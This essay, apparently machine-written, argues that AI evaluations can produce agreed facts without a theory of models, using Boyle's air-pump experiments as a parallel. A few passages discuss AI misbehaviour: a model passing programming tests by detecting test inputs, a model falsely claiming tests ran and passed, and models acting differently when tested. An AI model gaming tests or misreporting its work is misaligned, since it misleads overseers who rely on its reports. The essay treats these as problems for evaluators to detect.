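# Procedural consensus and reproducible evaluation of systems without a settled theory

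## Agreeing on what happened without agreeing on why

Two laboratories can agree that an AI model answered 70% of the questions on a test correctly, even if neither can explain how the model produces its answers. They followed the same rules for asking the questions and marking the answers, and either could rerun the test to check the result. *Procedural consensus* is agreement on a result based on shared rules for producing and checking it, rather than a shared explanation. Experimental science has relied on it since at least the 1660s, when Robert Boyle separated his reports of what happened in an air pump from the question of what caused it.

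Whether people can agree on what an AI system did without agreeing on why now has practical consequences. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, and that an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Such rules are useful only if an outsider's finding can settle a question between people who don't share an explanation of the system.

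### A model, a test and a score

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into short fragments, called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic, whose constants, called *weights*, number in the billions and in some models the trillions. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, at first so that the model predicted the next token better and later so that its answers scored higher. The developer knows every step of the arithmetic and how the weights were produced, but cannot say why these weights yield a right answer to one algebra problem and a wrong answer to the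 next.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Suppose the two laboratories use one with 500 mathematics problems, each with a known answer. The *harness*, the software that runs the benchmark, adds a few lines of instructions to each problem, sends it to the model, finds the final answer in the reply and compares it with the key. It counts 350 matches, a score of 70%. When a task has no single right answer, another language model often does the scoring. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats this as a normal part of automated evaluation.

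The figure of 70% is shorthand for the fact that this model, under particular settings, got 350 of these 500 problems right. Whoever ran the test chose the wording of the instructions, how long the model could work on each problem, how many attempts it got and how much randomness to allow in selecting tokens. Laboratories do not yet make these choices uniformly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for one model, GPT-5, on one mathematics benchmark. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide, the US standards institute NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

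### What the two laboratories agree on

Suppose also that staff at one laboratory think the model has learnt general methods of algebra, while staff at the other suspect that it recombines worked solutions from its training text. Both laboratories still accept the figure of 350, even though the two accounts lead to different expectations about unfamiliar problems and nobody can decide between them by looking at the weights.

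A *settled theory*, meaning an accepted account of how a system works from which one can derive its behaviour in new conditions, would end their dispute. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a thrown tennis ball. Anyone who knows its position, velocity and acceleration can use the laws of motion to work out where it will go, even for a throw nobody has made before. They judge that AI research is far from having such a theory. The main exception they allow is the scaling law, a formula for forecasting a model's average error in predicting text from its size and the computing power used to train it. Developers use these formulas to plan training runs, and researchers have extended the forecasts to some benchmarks. But one can fit a curve to past training runs without knowing why it has that shape, and Biderman and colleagues do not count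 that as understanding. They would look for progress in three increasingly difficult abilities: forecasting a model's properties before training ends, redirecting a training run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces the properties one wants.

People can agree on useful results well before they have a theory to explain them. Biderman and colleagues recall that the Wright brothers made tables of lift and drag from wind-tunnel measurements, and that a full theory of flight came later. An engineer could use such a table, or check an entry in it, without knowing why a curved wing lifts.

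Procedural consensus differs from majority opinion because it rests on a test that others can rerun. If nine out of ten specialists told a pollster that the model was good at algebra, the tenth would learn only what colleagues believe. Deference to an authority is more similar to procedural consensus, since both require trust. A customer who accepts the 70% because the developer has a good name is deferring, and would have accepted 80% for the same reason. Procedural consensus requires trust because hardly anyone repeats a test in person, and most people rely on a *witness*: a person, institution or device whose report gives others reason to accept that a result occurred. It differs from deference in that somebody other than the witness could check the report and find it wrong. If nobody can do this, procedural consensus becomes more like deference, however detailed the published procedure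 is.

People can agree on an explanation without any result to support it. Two engineers may both believe that models do well at algebra because the training text is full of worked solutions, even if neither has ever tested a model. If they later gave up this explanation, any score that someone had properly measured in the meantime would still be valid.

### Doing it again

One laboratory can check the other's result by *reproduction*, which means getting the same result again from the same materials, code or data, or by *replication*, which means getting a matching result in a new trial by other people with their own set-up. In the running case, the second laboratory reproduces the score if it uses the first one's problems, harness and settings and again counts about 350 solved problems. It replicates the score if it writes its own harness, collects its own problems of the same kind and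 difficulty, and finds that the model solves about 70% of them. The two checks catch different faults. Reproduction will expose a slip in the counting, or a lucky run that the first laboratory chose to publish, but not mistakes in the answer key, because the second run uses the same key.

These definitions are close to those of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) quotes the Association's definitions in full. Under them, a result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it "using the author's own artifacts", and replicable if the group can obtain it with artifacts it made itself. Both definitions require the measurement to agree "with stated precision". If the second laboratory counts 346 where the first counted 350, whether it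 has obtained the same result depends on the margin the two allowed beforehand.

Machine learning researchers do not keep to this usage. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 that were presented as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and found that the literature used the three words interchangeably. By the association's definitions, only about 45% of the papers dealt mainly with any of the three. The largest group, about a fifth, dealt with how to decide which of several models is better. *Rethinking Reproducibility in the Classical (HPC)-Quantum Era* (2026) notes that other scientific disciplines also use "reproducibility" and "replicability" inconsistently and often in contradictory senses.

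Commercial models raise a difficulty that more consistent terminology would not remove. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* reports that an attempt to repeat published studies of such models fitted neither definition. The models had changed since the original studies, and the original researchers' materials were imperfect. A repeat trial under those conditions uses neither the same measuring system nor an independently built one.

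### Two senses of "cannot be inspected"

People who say a model cannot be inspected may mean that nobody understands its weights, even with full access to them, or that the developer will not give them access. These two problems have different remedies and different consequences for procedural consensus.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can record all of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes activations as "opaque to a human reader". Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers do. One of the field's leading groups, at the AI developer Anthropic, introduces its work on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

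For years that group tried to explain networks fully by breaking them into components a person can understand, then describing how those components interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that the group's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and meanwhile developers need to find out why their systems misbehave. Lindsey adds that a model's written output may reveal less than it used to, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

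Partial methods have made progress. One method, built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into ordinary text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the text has to carry information about what the model was computing. However, the training does not require the text to be a faithful explanation, and the researchers checked their case studies by independent methods. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text already form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its working systems, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

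Researchers have long worried that individual neurons in a network respond to jumbles of unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field misread this evidence. In the image model that contributed most to the worry, almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata holds, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in the largest language models. That would be a large step, but knowing what each part responds to is still some way from deriving what the whole will do in a new situation. Biderman and colleagues point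 out that researchers who find a mechanism in one model typically do not know whether it also exists in a larger version or in one whose training started from different random numbers. As of December 2026, there is no settled theory of these systems.

The other obstacle is that a developer can decide not to release a model's weights to the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls such models *closed-weight*, and many of the most capable models are of this kind. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* recorded that Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of frontier models, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba had published only the weights of less capable models. Outsiders usually use a closed-weight model through an API, which lets them send text to the developer's computers and get text back. Developers have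 both security and commercial reasons for not giving more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that access to a model's internals allows the most accurate evaluations, but warns that an evaluator with this access could reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even the weights.

Charnock and colleagues confirm that most outside evaluations have gone through an API. The exceptions are recent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, though the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had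 promised.

Lack of access to a model and lack of understanding of how it works are separate obstacles. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but nobody understands how it works. The developer of a closed-weight model has all its weights and understands it hardly any better. The distinction is important for procedural consensus because two laboratories with the same weights can test exactly the same model, even if they disagree about how it works. A laboratory with only API access has to rely on the developer even to confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month.

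### The argument

Boyle called an experimental result a *matter of fact* if a community accepted that it had happened, whatever its cause. Six premises support the claim that AI systems can yield matters of fact and that these can guide decisions about the systems.

1. People can state a result without committing themselves to a theory of it. "The model got 350 of these 500 problems right" has to mean the same to the laboratory that credits the model with algebra and to the one that does not.
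2. People who were absent can have good reason to accept the result. Nearly everyone who relies on the score will have seen neither the test nor its raw output.
3. Others can repeat the procedure, and can tell whether they did so properly. If the second laboratory gets 55%, it needs some way to find out whether the first score was wrong or its own harness is faulty.
4. A repeated result supports predictions about new cases. A school that wants a mathematics tutor cares about its pupils' questions, which are not among the 500.
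5. The system behaves alike whether or not somebody is testing it.
6. Independent parties get enough access to do the checking.

Therefore people can reach consensus of Boyle's kind about AI systems.

The first three premises concern a test that has already taken place. If they held and the fourth did not, the two laboratories would agree on a matter of fact about 500 problems but could tell the school very little. The fifth covers one way a prediction might fail, which Boyle had no reason to consider because a glass vessel does not respond to the presence of observers. The sixth depends largely on what companies and governments decide, so it may hold for one model and fail for another released in the same week. If it fails, the second and third might still hold, but only for the developer's own staff.

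None of the six requires anyone to understand the model. A settled theory would make several of them less pressing, because evaluators could use it to work out how the model would handle the school's questions and whether being tested affected it. Without such a theory, they have to rely on the procedures for both.

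## Facts kept apart from causes: Boyle's air pump

When Robert Boyle began his experiments on air in the late 1650s, natural philosophers had been arguing for years about an experiment that Evangelista Torricelli introduced in 1644. The experimenter fills a glass tube with mercury, stops the open end with a finger and turns the tube upside down in a dish of mercury. When the experimenter removes the finger, the mercury sinks to about 29 inches above the dish and stays there, leaving a clear gap at the top of the tube.

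People disagreed about what held the mercury up and what was in the gap. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, describe four answers. University philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle held that the gap contained air, which had stretched as far as it could. Descartes thought that the weight of the atmosphere held the mercury up and that an invisible "subtle matter" filled the gap. Roberval believed that the gap was empty, and that nature's horror of a vacuum held the mercury up but had a limit. Torricelli and Pascal thought that the gap was empty and that the weight of the atmosphere held the mercury up. Supporters of all four answers could state that the mercury had stopped at 29 inches. The first premise requires only this, and Boyle tried to turn this premise into a way of doing science.

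### How the pump worked

Boyle's *New Experiments Physico-Mechanicall Touching the Air* (1660) describes the air pump that Robert Hooke had built for him by 1659. The *receiver*, at the top, was a glass globe of about 30 quarts with a four-inch hole for inserting apparatus and a brass cover to close it. Its neck pointed down and ended in a tap. The brass cylinder below the tap was about 14 inches long and three inches across inside, and held a close-fitting wooden piston that Boyle called the *sucker*. A crank and a toothed iron bar moved the sucker up and down. The *valve* was a small hole at the top of the cylinder with a brass peg to close it.

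To take air out of the globe, the operator shut the tap, wound the sucker to the top of the cylinder and put in the peg. Winding the sucker down left an airless space above it. The operator then opened the tap, and part of the air in the globe rushed into the cylinder. The operator shut the tap, pulled out the peg and wound the sucker up, which drove that air into the room.

Each stroke removes a fixed fraction of the remaining air, so it removes less than the stroke before. If the globe has volume *V* and the cylinder *v*, the share of the air left after *n* strokes is (*V*/(*V* + *v*))ⁿ. With Boyle's dimensions, each stroke removes a little over a twentieth of the remaining air, and a perfectly tight pump would have needed just over 40 strokes to remove nine-tenths of the original air.

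Boyle sealed the pump's joints with plaster, salad oil, and a cement of pitch, resin and wood ash, but he never managed to empty the receiver completely or to stop it from leaking. He therefore limited himself to trials that he could finish quickly, while the pump drew air out faster than it leaked in. He also defined "vacuum" as a space with no air in it, or almost none, which might still contain something else.

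### Mercury inside the receiver

If the weight of the atmosphere holds up the mercury in Torricelli's tube, the mercury should drop to the level of the dish when the tube is above the atmosphere. Nobody could take a tube that high, so Boyle put one in the air pump's receiver and pumped out the air, hoping to get the same effect. He called this trial, his seventeenth, the main result he had promised himself from the machine.

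Boyle lowered a tube nearly three feet long, standing in a vessel of mercury, into the receiver and sealed the cover around the tube's protruding upper end. Closing the receiver did not change the height of the mercury in the tube. The first stroke of the pump lowered it by more than an inch, and further strokes lowered it by less and less. After about a quarter of an hour it would go no lower. Three mathematicians who watched a repeat judged that it stood within an inch of the level in the vessel. The mercury rose when Boyle let air in and stopped when he shut the tap. When he forced in extra air, it climbed above its usual height. In a receiver holding less than a quart, a single stroke lowered it by 18½ inches on one occasion and 19½ on another.

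Boyle reported all of this as fact. He proposed a probable cause, the *spring* of the air, meaning its tendency to expand and so press on whatever confines it. Once he closed the receiver, the glass cut the mercury off from the weight of the atmosphere, and the air inside weighed only two or three ounces, far too little to balance the mercury. Yet the mercury stayed up, so he reasoned that the enclosed air had to be pressing on it in some way other than by its weight. He attributed the last inch of mercury to leaks.

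Boyle deliberately left two questions open, one of which was what gives air its spring. Its particles might be like the hairs in a fleece of wool, which push back when squeezed, or they might whirl about and knock each other away, as Descartes supposed. Boyle used the fleece because it was easier to picture, but he did not insist on it, since his business was "only to manifest, that the Air has a Spring".

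The other question was whether the pump had produced a true vacuum, with nothing in it. Light passed through the emptied receiver, and a magnet outside it still moved a needle inside, so perhaps some fine matter remained. But those who denied that a vacuum was possible had no experiment to show that such matter filled the space. They argued from the definition of body as whatever has extension, which makes an extended space without body a contradiction. Boyle concluded that the dispute was "rather a Metaphysical, than a Physiological Question", meaning that it was not about observable nature, and he dropped it.

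### Marbles that would not part

Two very smooth pieces of marble stick together when pressed face to face. Boyle thought that air pushing up on the lower stone held it in place. In his thirty-first experiment, he expected the stone to fall once the pump had removed the air, but it did not.

Boyle could not get marbles smooth enough to hold together for more than a minute or two, less time than he needed to empty the receiver. So he wetted the faces with alcohol, hung a four-ounce weight from the lower marble and pumped. He reported that the marbles stayed together. He suggested, "without improbability", that the cause was the pressure of the air still in the receiver. He would not decide whether the alcohol had helped to hold them together, and he did not mention the vacuum, although philosophers on both sides of that dispute had been using cohering marbles as evidence for centuries.

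Shapin and Schaffer point out that Boyle used the same leak to explain why the mercury had not fallen all the way and to defend his theory when the marbles had not fallen at all. He had evidence for this from another trial, which showed that the air left in the receiver could support more than a foot of water. On a marble 2⅓ inches square, that pressure comes to more than two pounds, while the lower marble and the weight attached to it must together have weighed less than one. But he could not rule out that the alcohol had glued the marbles together.

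### The clock and the gap on the page

Boyle and his allies compared nature to a clock. Anyone can read the hour from the hands, but several kinds of works could be driving them. Likewise, one can be sure of an effect and still have to guess at its mechanism. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, explains that this view lowered the standard of certainty for physics. Until about 1660, English writers had kept the words "knowledge" and "science" for what one could demonstrate with certainty, as in geometry, and had called everything else opinion. The experimenters aimed for "moral certainty" about facts, the assurance a judge needed to convict, and settled for probability about causes.

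Boyle also used the layout of his book to separate facts from causes. He wrote in the preface that he had usually left "a conspicuous interval" between the account of an experiment and his reflections on it, so that readers who wanted only the account could skip the rest. He wrote firmly about what had happened and often used "perhaps" when explaining why. He thought theories should be "looked upon only as temporary ones" (quoted in Dorothy Bishop and Eoin Gill, *Boyle's research programme*, James Lind Library, 2019).

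Boyle did not always keep facts apart from causes. In the middle of the mercury narrative he writes that the metal "began to ascend (or rather to be impelled upwards)". A reader who believed that something above the mercury was pulling it could accept "ascend" but not "impelled upwards". Boyle also changed how he treated the spring of the air. Shapin and Schaffer observe that he introduced it in the first experiment as a "notion" and by the twentieth considered it "abundantly evinced", but did not explain what had changed its status.

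### Hobbes's objections

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, best known for his political treatise *Leviathan*, attacked the whole enterprise in a Latin dialogue of August 1661. Boyle replied in the second edition of *New Experiments* in 1662. The following account of Hobbes's case comes from Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), which includes *Seeing and Believing*.

Hobbes began with the pump's leaks. He believed that the world contains no empty space, so a piston moving down must push air out of its way, and this air can only go past the leather and into the cylinder. He argued that no seal could keep it out, because leather and brass never touch at every point and the finest part of the air is infinitely divisible. On his account, the receiver was as full after pumping as before, and the operator had only produced "a very vehement wind" inside it. If so, the falling mercury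 could not show what happens when air is absent.

Boyle had admitted the leaks, and he could answer that better workmanship reduced them. Before the first edition appeared, he had already improved the pump enough to keep outside air out for a whole day, and he later had a version built with its cylinder under water. He could also use the mercury as a gauge. It had stopped an inch from the bottom, so the remaining air pressed with roughly a thirtieth of its normal force. But this estimate depends on air pressure holding the mercury up, which Hobbes did not accept. Better workmanship also could not keep out a fluid that could pass through any seal. Boyle replied that anyone who believed in such a fluid should find an experiment in which it made a difference, and that otherwise it belonged to metaphysics. He later looked for signs of it himself.

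Hobbes also held that nobody could interpret the trials without first knowing the nature of air, including why it had a spring. He took air to be a mixture of a pure fluid with particles of earth and water, and thought this mixture explained its spring. Boyle's practice shows that the trials could be interpreted without knowing the cause of the spring. The fleece and the whirling particles are incompatible accounts of air, yet both imply that the mercury should fall when less air presses on it. Boyle needed to know that air pushes back, and he had separate evidence for that, such as a limp bladder that swelled in the receiver.

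A more troublesome objection was that experimenters cannot keep facts separate from causes, because every instrument has assumptions about nature built into it, and an opponent can always challenge them. Hobbes accordingly treated Boyle's conjectures as claims about real causes, even though Boyle hedged them. Boyle replied that Hobbes had disputed his interpretations and not his facts. This is correct about the movement of the mercury, but Boyle also counted the removal of the air among his facts, and Hobbes flatly denied that the air had been removed.

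Finally, Hobbes denied that the experiments were philosophy at all. To him, philosophy meant showing how effects follow from causes, or working back from effects to causes. He held that someone who could do this would need only one experiment, and that even a long series would not help someone who could not. This was partly a dispute over the word "philosophy", and Boyle had never claimed to offer demonstrations. But not knowing the causes left Boyle unable to predict the result for a new pump because, as he admitted in 1660, he had no rule for how far the mercury should drop at each stroke.

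### An opponent who accepted the facts

The Jesuit Franciscus Linus disagreed with Boyle about causes at least as much as Hobbes did. Linus granted that air has some weight and some spring, but thought them much too weak to hold up 29 inches of mercury. In his view, an invisible thread, the *funiculus*, hung from the top of the tube and held the mercury up from inside. He took the failure with the marbles as evidence against Boyle's theory, whereas Boyle had blamed the pump.

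Since Linus accepted the reported results, he and Boyle could look for a result on which their explanations differed. Boyle found one in the Torricellian experiment that Pascal had arranged on the Puy de Dôme in central France, where the mercury stood about three inches lower at the summit than at the foot. Linus could blame the mercury's fall in the receiver on the unnatural stretching of the air that the pump had left behind, but no pump had been used on the mountain.

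Boyle also tested whether air was too weak. He poured mercury into a long J-shaped tube with its short end sealed, trapping some air there. When the trapped air had shrunk to half its volume, it was supporting about 29 inches more mercury than before, so its pressure had doubled. Such measurements led to the rule that pressure and volume are inversely proportional, now called Boyle's law. Boyle had lacked a rule of this kind in 1660, and he still did not need to know what made air springy.

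Boyle replied courteously to Linus and welcomed him as someone who argued in the right way. According to Shapin and Schaffer, Boyle also found Linus a harder opponent than Hobbes, because Linus conceded that air had a limited spring and Hobbes conceded nothing. But the argument with Linus led to a new measurement, while the argument with Hobbes kept returning to whether such measurements could settle anything.

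### The historians' dispute

Other historians have severely criticised Shapin and Schaffer's book. John Heilbron, reviewing it in 1989, praised its attention to the difficulty of repeating experiments, but doubted that the politics of Restoration England had shaped the politics of the Royal Society as closely as the book claims. He also faulted it for making no comparison with experimenters elsewhere in Europe. Lawrence Principe, whose book *The Aspiring Adept* (1998) is about Boyle's long pursuit of alchemy, argues that many of Shapin and Schaffer's conclusions rest on an inaccurate and sometimes anachronistic picture of Boyle's work.

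The part about Hobbes has fared worst. Shapin and Schaffer connect his denial of the vacuum with his fear that priests would use talk of immaterial things to divide people's loyalty to the king. Noel Malcolm points out in *Aspects of Hobbes* (2002) that Hobbes was already attacking immaterial substances while he still believed in the vacuum, so the two views did not depend on each other. Frank Horstmann (2012) goes further and accuses Shapin and Schaffer of mistranslating and misrepresenting Hobbes throughout. The 2011 reissue of *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* added a new introduction and left out their translation of Hobbes's dialogue, but did not revise the main text.

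None of this affects the account of the pump, the two trials, the refusal to debate the vacuum or the gap on the page, all of which are in Boyle's own book. Shapin and Schaffer do get one detail wrong, since they describe the marbles as discs and Boyle says they were square. Hobbes's objection about leaks does not depend on their translation, because he repeated it in an English work of 1678. The account of his views on facts and causes depends more on their reading of him, but those views would be good objections even if Hobbes had put them less clearly. The political explanation of the quarrel is the least secure part, and the case for separating facts from causes does not need it.

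### Does "the air was drawn out" contain a theory?

Anyone in the room could see a man turning a crank and mercury moving down a tube. But to say that air had left the receiver, they had to believe that the sucker left an airless space behind it and that the seals kept out most of the outside air.

Even the reported height of the mercury depends on a convention, the unit of length. Boyle was "amazed" and perplexed to find about 29½ inches where foreign authors had reported 27, until he worked out that most of the difference came from their longer unit.

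One can arrange the possible reports of the trial by how much they assume:

- The operator worked the pump for a quarter of an hour, and the mercury sank to within an inch of the vessel.
- The pump removed most of the air from the receiver.
- The mercury sank because the remaining air pressed on it less strongly.
- The space in the receiver was empty.

Hobbes could accept only the first of these statements. Linus could accept that the pump had removed air, but not Boyle's account of why the mercury sank. A follower of Descartes could accept both and still deny that the space was empty. The line between facts and causes therefore depends on who is arguing. When someone objects to a statement, the others can usually find one that assumes less and that everybody accepts. The new statement is also less informative, and the one Hobbes could accept gives the reader very little information about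 air.

Boyle wanted the marbles to fall, and they did not. He could choose how to describe or excuse that outcome but could not change it, so facts are more than whatever a group agrees to call facts. Some assumptions are also safer than others. The evidence that air had been removed did not all depend on mercury. The German experimenters whose pump had inspired Boyle's found that their glass vessel was more than an ounce lighter after pumping. Hobbes might have replied that a lighter fluid had replaced a heavier one, but then he would have granted that something had left. Boyle and Linus could safely treat "the air was drawn out" as a fact because their grounds for it did not depend on either the spring or the thread. People can state a result without committing themselves to the theory in dispute, though not without any theory at all. The first premise holds in this weaker form, which is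 all the argument requires.

### "The model solved the task" and "the model lied"

The same test works on reports about AI. For the 500 mathematics problems, the report that assumes least is that the harness found 350 final answers matching the key. "The model solved 350 problems" assumes a little more. Staff who think the model recombines worked solutions from its training text may object that copying a solution is not solving a problem. The laboratories can then report only the matching answers, or agree that "solved" means only that the answers matched. In programming tasks, a model's program may pass every test because it does the job, or because it detects the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. "Passed every test" is true in both cases, but "solved the task" is safe to report only if somebody has also tried the program on inputs outside the tests.

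"The model lied" is harder to cut down in this way. In ordinary use, lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. The word therefore makes a claim about what caused the statement, even though it looks like a report of fact. Suppose a model reports that it ran a set of tests and they passed, but the log of its actions contains no such run. Everyone can agree that the statement was false. It may have come from something like an intention to deceive, from a habit of ending reports in the usual way, or from confusion with an earlier run. Redefining "lied" as "made a false statement" would end the dispute, but it would leave out the possible intent to deceive, which is what worried people.

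Evaluators can still narrow down the possible causes without reading the weights, much as Boyle let air in and out to see whether the mercury level changed. They can delete the earlier run from the model's record, or vary whether a false report would earn it a better score. If the false reports continued after the deletion but became rare once they no longer improved the score, deception would be a better explanation than confusion with the earlier run. Habit would remain possible, since training may have rewarded such endings in just those situations. Following Boyle's separation of facts from causes, the evaluators could publish the number of false reports under each condition as matters of fact, and use the word "lied" only in a separate discussion of what the numbers mean.

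## Witnesses, written reports and public demonstrations

Boyle could treat the fall of the mercury separately from the question of its cause, but very few people saw it fall. Air pumps were expensive and hard to operate, and Shapin could trace no more than about seven from the decade after Boyle's first. Everyone else had to rely on someone's word. The argument's second premise is that people who weren't present at an experiment can have good reason to rely on someone's word about it.

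Boyle thought one person's observation was not enough to establish a matter of fact, however carefully that person ran the experiment. To add witnesses, he performed experiments before an audience, told readers how to repeat them, and wrote reports detailed enough for readers to picture an experiment without repeating it.

### An audience and a register

Boyle wrote that many of the trials took place "in the presence of Ingenious Men". When a result was especially important or doubtful, he named the observers and gave their qualifications. The mathematicians John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren watched his main mercury experiment, and Boyle wrote that he was glad of "such judicious and illustrious witnesses". The Royal Society, which English experimenters founded in 1660, had the pump brought into its ordinary meeting rooms. Hooke drew up a procedure under which some of those present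 would sign the record of each experiment.

Boyle compared the witnessing of experiments with testimony in criminal law. One witness could not convict a person of murder, he wrote, but two ordinarily could, even if neither was more credible than the single witness. Each testimony was only probable, but two that agreed could amount to moral certainty. In his 1667 history of the Royal Society, Thomas Sprat took the comparison further. Courts settled matters of life and property on the word of two or three witnesses, so he thought nobody could object to relying on sixty or a hundred for a question of knowledge.

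Shapin found in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England* that Boyle never named more than three witnesses to an experiment, and that the Society's weekly meetings probably drew about 40 people at most. Three witnesses may be enough to establish where the mercury stopped, but witnesses can vouch only for what they could observe, and Wallis, Ward and Wren could not see the spring of the air. Readers of Boyle's book also could not question the witnesses, as a court would, and learned only that three respected men had agreed.

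Boyle's second method was to have readers repeat the experiments themselves, which would have freed them from relying on testimony. He wrote *New Experiments* as a letter to his nephew, Lord Dungarvan, so that Dungarvan could repeat the trials "without mistake, and with as little trouble as possible". Hardly anyone managed to, as Boyle later admitted, so he had to persuade readers mostly through his written reports.

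### Reports that let readers picture the trial

Shapin's name for the third method is *virtual witnessing*, which means accepting a result because a detailed report lets the reader picture the experiment. Boyle hoped that his narratives would give people "as distinct an idea" of a trial as they needed for their own reasoning. He used four main devices:

- He described the circumstances of each trial at great length. This helped anyone who wanted to repeat it, and it also made new and surprising results easier to believe. He even defended his long sentences, saying that he would rather break the rules of good style than leave out something useful.
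- He paid for engravings of the actual pump, with shading and cut-away parts, where a simple diagram would have explained the principle. Another picture showed a mouse lying dead in the receiver. Such images suggested that the thing had really happened, and helped readers who found it hard to imagine apparatus from words.
- He reported failures, including leaks and trials that went wrong. Beginners would then not despair when their own trials failed, and readers could see that he was not hiding awkward results.
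- He wrote modestly. Besides hedging his explanations, he published separate essays on groups of experiments instead of a complete system of nature, and cited other authors as witnesses to facts and not as judges of what was true. He also said that he had avoided studying Descartes and other system-builders closely, so that no theory would prejudice him.

A dishonest writer could use all of these devices, though some are riskier than others. Anyone who was in the room, or who owns another pump, could contradict each added detail. Reporting a failure gives opponents an argument, as Boyle's report of his failed marble experiment gave Linus one. Modest wording carries almost no risk, so it is weak evidence of honesty.

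None of the four helps with a circumstance the writer never noticed. Shapin points out that no report can include everything that might affect an experiment, so Boyle always had to choose what to include. He could choose only from what he had seen and thought worth mentioning.

### Who counted as a witness

Boyle seldom handled the apparatus himself. His paid assistants did, and Shapin notes that they mostly appear in the reports unnamed, when something has gone wrong, such as a pump exploding or a glass being badly ground. Denis Papin was an exception, and Boyle acknowledged that Papin ran the air-pump trials published in 1680 and wrote the accounts of them. Even so, Boyle stressed that he had attended the most important trials, and the book came out under his name.

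Assistants' testimony was discounted because a person who depends on an employer may say what the employer wants to hear. A gentleman supposedly had no such motive, and denying what he said he had seen came close to calling him a liar. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, explains that Boyle's circle applied the same reasoning to the poor and to women, whom they considered too dependent on others to be reliable. In an argument about water pressure, Boyle gave more weight to its effects on lifeless objects than to the reports of "ignorant divers", whose expectations might influence what they felt. In 1667, the Royal Society chose Arthur Coga, who was poor and possibly mad, for an experimental transfusion of sheep's blood. But Coga had a Cambridge degree, so members felt able to believe his account of how he felt afterwards.

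There is good reason to be cautious about a witness who is paid, including today when an AI developer pays outsiders to evaluate its models. But social rank was a poor guide to whether a witness was biased. Boyle had high rank and still wanted his experiments to succeed, while the people who worked the air pump every day were well placed to know where it leaked.

Politeness also hindered checking. In 1667 a fellow of the Society openly doubted a report from physicians in Danzig that they had transfused animal blood into people. Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, privately warned him that such remarks would ruin the exchange of results with foreigners. Oldenburg may have been right, but if members are expected to keep their doubts to themselves, readers cannot take their silence as a sign that they found nothing wrong.

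### Hobbes's objection to the room

Hobbes thought the experiments were public only in pretence. In *Dialogus physicus* (1661) he compared the experimenters to dealers in exotic animals, "which are not to be seen without payment". One speaker in the dialogue asks whether anybody may come to the meetings and give an opinion on the experiments, and learns that the place is not public. He replies that the master of the place could then turn fifty witnesses into a hundred whenever he liked. Shapin and Schaffer draw out a further objection, that people who saw an experiment on different occasions had not witnessed the same event. Each could only tell the others what he had seen, and Hobbes saw no reason to treat a collection of such testimonies as more than testimony.

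He was right that access to the room was restricted. A rule the Society drafted in 1663 required visitors to leave once the president took the chair, unless they were barons, royal councillors or eminent foreigners, or had special permission. Boyle's laboratories were in his homes, and visitors generally needed an introduction unless he knew them personally or by reputation.

Boyle could have conceded all this and still defended his reports. They were testimony, but so is most of what anyone knows about distant places and past events, and testimony should be judged by its quality. Hobbes also assumed that witnesses are more useful when they watch together, yet courts often keep witnesses apart so that they cannot copy each other's answers. And although Boyle could choose who came to see his pump, he could not control what Christiaan Huygens would find with another one in The Hague. This last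 reply is the strongest in principle, since it appeals to people whom Boyle could neither invite nor exclude. In the 1660s it was weak in practice because there were so few pumps.

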